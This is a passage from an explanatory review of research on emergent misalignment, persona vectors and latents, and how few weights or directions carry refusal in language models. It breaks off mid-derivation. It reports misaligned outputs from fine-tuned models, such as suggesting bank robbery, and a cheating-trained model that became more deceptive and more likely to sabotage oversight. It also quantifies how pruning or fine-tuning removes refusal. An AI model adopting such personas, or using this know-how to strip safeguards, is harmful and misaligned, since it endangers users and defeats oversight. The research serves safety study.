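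Traits respond differently to steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable if it started low and barely moved, or if the model would not produce the examples needed for a steering vector. Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable and 1 intractable. GPT-OSS had 29 natural, 18 steerable and 6 intractable.

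All nine traits related to work as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, gained the most from steering. Steering Qwen along two vectors at once weakened both traits in 40 of 171 pairs, and all 40 combined two steerable traits.

A ceiling effect limits the "natural" label, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points even if a single direction controls it completely. Zeng and colleagues also did not systematically steer in the negative direction, so their audit shows which traits steering can add, but not whether it could remove good defaults such as empathy or trustworthiness. Losing those defaults is the more pressing concern for a model that keeps learning.

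A vector from a fine-tuned variant of GPT-OSS raised the original model's evil score to as much as 62 out of 100, although the trait had appeared intractable. The researchers could not extract a vector from the original because it refused to write examples of evil behaviour for them to average. The remaining refusals occurred in its chain of thought, where the model detected that its reasoning was heading towards harmful content and changed course. The study did not test random vectors for comparison, so some of the effect may come from general disturbance.

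### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The effect therefore seemed to depend on what the code implied about its author as well as on the code itself.

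Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each request, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers made similar sets of secure and insecure code, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each dataset.

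They then asked each copy 44 questions on other subjects. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the sets of correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and people who check training data are more likely to miss it.

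Emergent misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it can't consist only of losing that training.

Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers rather than giving it bad answers to copy. A reward is a single number, whereas a fine-tuning example contains hundreds of words that might carry traces of a malicious character. The model still became misaligned in many of the areas tested, and more so if it had no earlier safety training. It sometimes referred to another identity, such as a "bad boy persona", in its chains of thought. The researchers conclude that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training can draw on a representation the model already has.

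### The toxic persona latent

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they call latents. Each latent has a direction and a strength that varies from token to token. They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer while the model read pretraining text, because they assumed that the important representations form during pretraining.

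The researchers compared each latent's average strength before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models made them less misaligned, so the 10 latents influence the behaviour and are not merely correlated with it.

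The most powerful latent responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and to role-play jailbreaks. Adding it makes GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character, so the researchers named it the toxic persona latent. Several of the other latents relate to sarcasm or satire.

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches the model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice can then make all of the examples more likely at once by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, rather than by teaching thousands of separate mistakes. That character also has views on money and politics, so the change spreads to those topics. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) puts the argument in terms of steering. If fine-tuning in effect adds a constant vector $b = \alpha v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a persona vector, then it is equivalent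 to steering along $v$ on every input. A very small trainable component could, in principle, learn such a constant.

Shifts along a persona vector can also help predict the result of training. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that data causing larger shifts along the evil vector led to stronger evil traits after fine-tuning. Data written in an evil character caused larger shifts than data that was merely incorrect.

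The toxic persona latent gave early warning of misalignment in OpenAI's tests. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code. The latent's activity rose substantially at 5 percent bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

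The latent also separated all of the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had picked the latents partly because they increased in nine of those misaligned models. The toxic persona also doesn't account for every kind of bad behaviour. Adding it produced more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did. Each training dataset activated a different mixture of latents.

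### How lasting is recovery?

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse in OpenAI's experiments. When Wang and colleagues further trained the insecure-code model on secure code, misalignment almost disappeared after 35 steps (120 examples according to the paper's text, 200 according to its summary table). Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

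The recovery was incomplete. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated good data had mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

If a few hundred examples can restore a model's character, the character of a model that keeps learning might shift back and forth with its recent data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples realigned the model after the first phase, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

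The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched their lengths, the model lost its apparent immunity, and the second phase of bad advice made it misaligned again. They conclude that response length largely explains the rapid realignment they first saw. Matching the lengths most clearly changed how long the recovery lasted, rather than whether it happened. They did not retest GPT-4o or the code data, so it is unknown whether length also affected OpenAI's result.

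Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. Turner and colleagues had reported that a very small adapter turns abruptly in a new direction as misalignment sets in. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases the adapter's direction oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is evidence against a reliable sign of misalignment in the adapter's weights. It isn't direct evidence about the toxic persona latent, which is a pattern in the activations.

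### One score, several kinds of misalignment

Most studies report the share of answers that a judge model considers misaligned on a short list of questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replaced this with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, from deception and sycophancy to help with weapons. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

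$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible worsening that actually took place. A rise from 60 to 80 percent gives 0.5, because the rate covered half the distance to 100. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
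| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Susceptibility was not clearly related to model size. Part of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost ability, since its capability test scores fell by 6.7 points. Qwen3.8 barely changed, although its adapters trained normally. Its unusual architecture may be the reason, because in 48 of its 64 layers the adapters did not reach the part that combines information across tokens. The small change may therefore reflect where the adapters were placed more than how resistant the model's character is to training. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

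The usual single score correlated well with the overall size of the shift (0.84) but did not show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of zero on the eight standard questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

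Refusal rates changed little by comparison. Rao and colleagues likewise saw no strong effect on a standard set of harmful requests, and they describe emergent misalignment as mainly harmful answers to innocent questions. But a steady refusal rate doesn't guarantee safe replies. Ministral produced much more dangerous content while its refusal rate fell by only 6 points. A developer who checked only refusals after each update could miss most of a change in character.

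### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If every kind of bad data pushed models along the same direction, developers could monitor or block that direction. The strongest evidence for a common direction comes from Nadaf, who looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

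Nadaf did this in four subject areas, including code, and obtained a four-dimensional subspace for each. The average overlap between them was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace changed nothing. Adding the shared subspace to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

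The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may partly explain why it worked. All the results come from one model, in which insecure code had a weak effect. Insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5 to 8.0 percent, so the contrast between them in the original discovery did not reappear.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units inside attention blocks, by how much each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of every copy. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output:

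| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, but they don't account for all of it, since much of it remained. Some overlap is also expected because the three copies started from the same weights and learned from data in the same format. The final test used only nine questions.

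Format turns out to matter a great deal. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted misalignment directions from models trained on a wider range of data and compared them:

| Starting model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
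| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets looked like ordinary conversation, but differed when one looked like programming. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Changing only the format of a dataset reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

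Li and colleagues propose that similarity to the training prompts explains a fine-tuned model's evil answers more simply than a change of persona does. For each test question, they measured how far its activation in the original model lay from the average activation of the training prompts. Questions closer to the training prompts drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. A model prompted to act evil showed no such pattern. This counts against the view that fine-tuning applies a constant push to every input, because the effect of such a push should depend less on the question. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, since it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best layer for each model.

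Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect depends on the question. Activations from before the harmful training accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. They describe the persona account as possibly "more high level and correlational than mechanistic". None of the learning schedules they tried clearly reduced broad misalignment while still teaching the model risky financial advice equally well.

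These findings are compatible if a model contains directions for bad characters but moves along them mainly on questions that resemble its training data. The steering experiments show that such directions exist before harmful training and influence behaviour on many subjects, and the fine-tuning experiments show that a few thousand narrow examples can shift a model along them. Datasets of conversational bad advice also produce similar directions within one model. Researchers still dispute whether every kind of bad data shifts a model along the same direction, and whether a "persona" causes bad behaviour to spread beyond the training subject or is only a description of the result. The evidence for a shared direction is strongest for requests for help and advice, which make up most conversations with users.

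## How few weights carry safety behaviour?

Papers on the fragility of safety training often cite an estimate that about 3 percent of a model's weights carry its safety behaviour. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed weights from two chat models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and measured how often they still refused. The resulting estimate concerns the weights, which are what training changes, whereas refusal directions and persona vectors exist in a model's activations. The experiment doesn't show that 3 percent of the weights hold everything that matters for refusal, so an update confined to the other 97 percent might still affect it. Later attempts to locate the same weights have had mixed results.

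### Where the 3 percent comes from

Wei and colleagues scored every weight twice, each time estimating how much the model's answers would change if that weight were zero. The first score used harmful requests that the model had refused, and the second used ordinary instructions with their answers. The researchers then took the weights that ranked highest for refusals and excluded any that also ranked high for ordinary answers. For example, if 40 of 1,000 weights rank high for refusals and 25 of those also rank high for ordinary answers, 15 remain, or 1.5 percent. They call the remaining weights "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single number in a weight matrix.

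The intact 7B model refused all the test requests under ordinary conditions and averaged 0.58 accuracy on six tests of general ability. The table shows the effect of removing different shares of its weights. An adversarial suffix is a string of text that attackers add to a request to defeat refusal.

| Weights removed | Attack success rate, ordinary requests | Attack success rate, adversarial suffix | General accuracy |
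|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 0.58 |
| 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 0.53 |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 0.51 |

After losing less than 1 percent of its weights, the model still refused most ordinary requests and failed mainly under attack. The 13B model was slightly more fragile. Removing 2.15 percent of its weights raised the attack success rate on ordinary requests to 98 percent and left its accuracy at 0.53.

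General ability fell more than Wei and colleagues suggest when they describe it as largely unaffected. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer about four, so guessing would score about 0.38. The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore removes about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The attack success rate also counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even a garbled one, so some of the apparent loss of refusal may be a loss of coherence.

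The paper's second figure, 2.5 percent, refers to ranks. A weight matrix can be expressed as a sum of simple patterns, each of which writes along a single direction, and its rank is the number of patterns it needs. The matrices in the 7B model have ranks of up to 4,096. Wei and colleagues scored these patterns in a similar way and isolated the part of the safety patterns at right angles to the patterns for general ability. Removing fewer than 100 of the resulting patterns from each matrix raised the attack success rate on ordinary requests to about 70 percent and left accuracy at 0.57 to 0.59. Removing six had about the same effect. The 13B model was more resistant. Its attack success rate was 30 to 41 percent while accuracy stayed at 0.60 or above, and reached 91 percent only when accuracy fell to 0.52.

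The two percentages measure different things. Each rank is a pattern that spans the whole matrix, so removing 2.5 percent of the ranks can slightly change nearly every weight. A low-rank adapter makes the same kind of change.

### Why the figure depends on the subtraction

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without subtracting anything, the 7B model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank for safety lowered accuracy to 0.38. The subtraction therefore excludes most of the weights that matter most for refusal from the 3 percent.

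The overlap is unsurprising because much of refusing depends on general language ability. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand that the user wants instructions, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a coherent reply. The 3 percent is what remains after the researchers excluded the weights that also support general ability, so its size depends on which examples they chose to represent that ability and how strict a cutoff they used.

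Information about harm is also much more widespread than one might expect from the 3 percent figure. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads. About half of the classifiers could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 95 percent accuracy, and even the worst was 78 percent accurate. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the most informative heads damaged refusal less than removing the weights left after the subtraction.

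Removing fewer than 3 percent of the weights can be enough. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used a different scoring rule on Llama 3.1 8B and reduced refusal about as much as the 2024 method did while removing about 2,600 times fewer weights. They report that the two sets of weights overlap by only 0.02 percent, which would mean that removing either of two almost separate sets makes refusal fail. But the paper measures other overlaps as the percentage of weights in either set that are in both. If it measured this one the same way, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.04 percent even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. The difference in size is therefore better evidence than the overlap that 3 percent is one of several possible answers.

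In that paper, Orgad and colleagues mainly studied the opposite behaviour, the ability to produce a harmful answer once something has bypassed refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, this ability depended on 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The weights they located using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Removing the same number of random weights of similar magnitude did not have the same effect. The method failed to isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't find a small, separable set of weights for every ability.

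Safety training seems to produce some of this concentration. Orgad and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B and found that the weights for harmful answers became separable from general ability, independently of refusal, only once preference training began. The separation was stronger in larger models.

Emergent misalignment also depends partly on a small number of weights. Orgad and colleagues located these weights using models trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice, then set them to zero in the original model before training it on bad advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice but produced fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. By contrast, Nadaf's removal of a shared persona subspace had also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Removing weights located with one subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another,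 but removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce it. Emergent misalignment and harmful answers therefore seem to rely on different weights.

### Different data, different weights

If a model had a fixed set of safety weights, different collections of harmful requests should lead researchers to the same set. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeating four published methods, including that of Wei and colleagues, with ten datasets each. If $S_i$ is the set of weights located with dataset $i$, they measured the overlap as

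$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|},$$

which is the number of weights that appear in all ten sets divided by the number that appear in at least one.

For the top 1 percent of safety weights in Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 0.29. It fell to 0.18 after the researchers subtracted the weights that mattered for general ability, so fewer than one in five of the supposedly safety-specific weights appeared every time. Other thresholds gave 0.17 to 0.24 after subtraction, and a second way of scoring weights gave 0.27 to 0.35.

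Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable safety region. This is fair, but their measure is strict because it excludes any weight missing from even one of the ten sets. Ten random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have almost none in common, so an overlap of 0.18 suggests that the sets share a common core, while their other weights depend on the data. They did not test whether removing only this core would stop a model from refusing.

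The overall figures understate how much the choice of data mattered. Nine of the ten datasets came from one source. In a test on Llama 3 8B with a method that scores whole rows and columns of weights, adding the last of these nine reduced the overlap by 3.3 percent, while adding the dataset from the other source last reduced it by 23.7 percent. Locating weights with one collection of harmful requests may therefore miss weights that matter for others.

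Some attempts to locate safety in larger parts of a network have failed. Li and colleagues could not reproduce a method that assigns safety to a run of consecutive layers. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer of the run appeared to be 13, 16 or 28, depending on the test data. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that handles images and text, after compression had removed half its weights. The rate of genuine refusals was 32.5 percent after removing 30 components marked as safety-critical and 32.6 percent after removing random ones. A set of individually chosen weights could still have mattered for safety in that model.

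### Moving weights between models

Removing weights shows which ones refusal depends on, but not which would be enough to produce it. To test the latter, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (August 2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart with the same architecture but no safety training, then counted how many harmful prompts the counterpart refused. They used two pairs of models, one based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each test, they chose 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the unmodified counterpart answered.

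| Model pair | Test set | Refusals after moving MLP weights | Refusals after moving attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 19 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 21 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Moving the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals in every comparison. A larger check of 100 prompts on the Qwen pair gave 61 refusals against 8. Wei and colleagues had also found that safety and general ability overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers.

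The comparison is uneven, however, because the Qwen pair has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, and the Llama pair has about four times as many. In three of the six comparisons, the MLP advantage was no larger than this ratio. The results show that most of the transferable refusal comes with the MLP weights, but only some of the comparisons suggest that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

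Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and searched for the best order to move them in, adding at each step the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but by small margins. Moved alone, this block restored 7, 3 and 10 refusals out of 30 in the Qwen pair and 2, 0 and 1 in the Llama pair. In two searches, it tied with other blocks on refusals and was chosen because the model gave more safe answers that weren't refusals. With 100 prompts, it restored 13 refusals and the next-best block 11.

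Other results from the same study are also evidence against a single location for refusal. Zong and colleagues moved all the weights in one half of the Qwen model's layers at a time. Moving the second half restored 44 refusals out of 100 and moving the first half restored 24, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. In the Llama pair, the first half accounted for most of the effect on two of the three test sets.

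The blocks' effects also don't simply add up. In the Llama pair on AdvBench, the eight blocks restored one refusal in total when moved separately, but 17 when moved together. Adding a block sometimes reduced refusal, as in the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, where six blocks restored 24 refusals and all seven restored 19. Such drops occurred in five of the six searches. The smaller ones could be due to chance, since the models' answers are randomly sampled and each test had only 30 prompts, but the 100-prompt check also showed a slight fall, from 64 to 61.

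Transplanting the MLP weights also made the Qwen model refuse more harmless prompts. In the larger check, it refused 33 of 100, compared with 2 when it received the attention weights. The prompts were chosen to reveal over-refusal, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. Still, refusals of harmful and harmless requests seem to depend on much the same weights in this model. The Llama pair showed no over-refusal on TwinPrompt, but that test had only five harmless prompts.

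### A test for a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a part of the weight changes made by training that was specific to safety, and found none. They tested five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

The experiment starts from the alignment update, which is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. For each weight matrix, the researchers split this update into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much of the change each accounts for. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, then

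$$P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$$

is a projection that keeps whatever lies along those directions and discards the rest. The researchers next fine-tuned the chat model on new data, which changed its weights by $\Delta$. They replaced $\Delta$ with $P_k\Delta$, so that only the part of the new learning along the alignment directions remained, and tested the resulting model.

They did this with 20,000 mathematical problems and, separately, with 4,000 harmful answers. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, keeping them should preserve much of what the model learned from the harmful answers and little of what it learned from the mathematics. As a control, they kept the same number of directions, chosen at random from the same update. The table shows the results when half of the directions were kept. The harm score runs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

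| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Top alignment directions | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harm score | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B, harm score | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

The top alignment directions preserved more of both useful and harmful learning than the random selection did. The two kinds of update also had the same share of their total size along these directions, so harmful learning was not concentrated there. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whatever its content.

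They describe the two effects as equal, but in their results harmful learning seems to have benefited more in some models. In Llama 2 7B, the top directions preserved 52 percent of the rise in harm, while the random selection preserved 21 percent. For the gain in mathematics, the figures were 60 and 50 percent. That gain is so small that rounding affects its percentages, and the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the alignment directions may have some special connection to safety, though not an exclusive one.

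In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter out harm. They trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill, and it worked no better than removing random directions.

They also compared the main directions of each kind of update and found the largest overlap between the harmful and useful updates. Harmful training partly undoes alignment, so one might have expected more overlap between the harmful and alignment updates, with both changing the same parts of the weights in opposite ways. The result may partly reflect the starting point and training settings that the harmful and useful updates had in common, which the developers' own alignment training did not share.

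The researchers also found no separate safety subspace when they repeated the projections with an update from training on safe answers alone, with a model that learned safety through preference training, and in ten individual layers of one model. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed stable throughout, so the projections had not simply damaged the models.

### How both results can hold

A behaviour can depend on a small set of weights even if those weights don't store it and other behaviours use them too. Wei and colleagues showed that a model's existing refusal behaviour fails without certain weights. Ponkshe and colleagues studied later training, and showed that useful and harmful learning rely on the same main directions of weight change.

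The rank result is harder to reconcile, because Wei and colleagues did find directions that mattered for refusal and were orthogonal to those for general ability. They derived these directions from a finished model's outputs as it refused requests, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues derived theirs from weight changes during training. Ponkshe and colleagues did not project new updates onto the directions Wei and colleagues found, which would have tested the disagreement directly.

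The single refusal direction is also compatible with the negative result. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on harmful and mathematical prompts, and found broad overlap between the subspaces that account for most of the activity. Such a comparison can easily miss a single direction, even if that direction controls refusal. If two subspaces have 100 dimensions each, a direction present in only one of them changes the overlap score by at most 0.01. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger assumption that safety occupies a stable subspace that developers could protect without affecting anything else.

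### What the figure means for a confined update

In two Llama 2 chat models, removing a carefully chosen set of up to 3 percent of the weights mostly stopped refusal, with some loss of general ability. This doesn't show that safety is stored in those weights, or that the same ones would matter in another model or for a different set of harmful requests. Three percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, which is more than the tens of millions trained in a typical adapter for a model of that size.

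The figure also doesn't show that the other 97 percent of weights are safe to train. Training can still make weights that played no part in refusal write along the refusal direction, and it could also change the inputs that the safety-critical weights receive from earlier layers. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights did little to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal, and they suggest that training may create new routes around the original mechanism.

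## Why does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusal?

A chat model can stop refusing after training on harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They tested each model in its standard form and after extra training on 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. The table includes MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25.

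| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, standard | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

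Fine-tuning weakened refusal much more than knowledge, but the standard Llama model still lost about a third of its margin over guessing on knowledge questions. That loss suggests the training was aggressive. It could change all the weights, and the model saw each example five times.

Other experiments found a milder form of the same effect. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured an attack success rate of 1.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning, 7.6 percent after training on school mathematics and 30.9 percent after training on conversation summaries. When Orgad and colleagues trained adapters on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, harmfulness also rose substantially in models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, including the larger ones.

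### Why unrelated training should miss

Each of a model's $n$ weights can be treated as one dimension, so that a training update is an arrow in $n$-dimensional space. A random arrow of length one has on average $1/n$ of its squared length along any given direction. If safety depends on only $d$ perpendicular directions, the arrow therefore has on average $d/n$ of its squared length along them. With 1,000 such directions in a model of 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the share for a random update is almost always close to this average. By this argument, training on school mathematics should barely affect refusal.

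How surprising the damage is depends on $d$, which nobody knows. Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' finding that removing 3 percent of the weights destroys refusal. If $d/n$ were also 3 percent, a random update would have 3 percent of its squared length, or 17 percent of its length, along sensitive directions, and some damage would be unsurprising.

The argument also leaves out how much harm a given amount of movement does. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the share of a real update's squared length inside their candidate safety subspaces grew in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace, as it would for a random update. But their projection experiments had shown that movement along the main alignment directions has an unusually large effect on behaviour. A small share of the update can therefore do a lot of damage if the model is very sensitive to movement in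 those directions.

### How training can bend towards sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues propose instead that training starts in a harmless direction and then turns. They treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing dangerous requests. A model's utility $u$ for a skill is the average log-probability it assigns to the ideal responses. Fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta$, and the damage to the skill is $\Delta u = u(\theta^*) - u(\theta)$.

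They assume that the starting model already matches the ideal responses exactly. The damage then equals the KL divergence between the old and new models, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This is zero at the start and can never be negative, so the starting point is the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. For small changes $\Delta\theta$, the damage depends on how steeply the valley curves:

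$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. Moving 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 causes damage of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the same distance along a direction with curvature 0.01 causes damage of only 0.00005.

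The theory applies when three conditions hold, which the paper calls the alignment instability condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all the curvature lies in $d$ directions, each with a curvature of at least $\lambda$.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning step has almost no component along those directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The number $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the strength of this effect, weighted by $F$.

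A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how fine-tuning can change a safety weight that its first step leaves alone. Suppose safety depends only on $b$, the fine-tuning loss is $a + ab$, and both weights start at zero. At first, changing $b$ alone does not affect the loss, so training lowers only $a$. Once $a$ is negative, raising $b$ also lowers the loss, so training starts to raise $b$. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $-t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$.

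The general case works the same way. Let $g$ be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. If training takes very small steps, then

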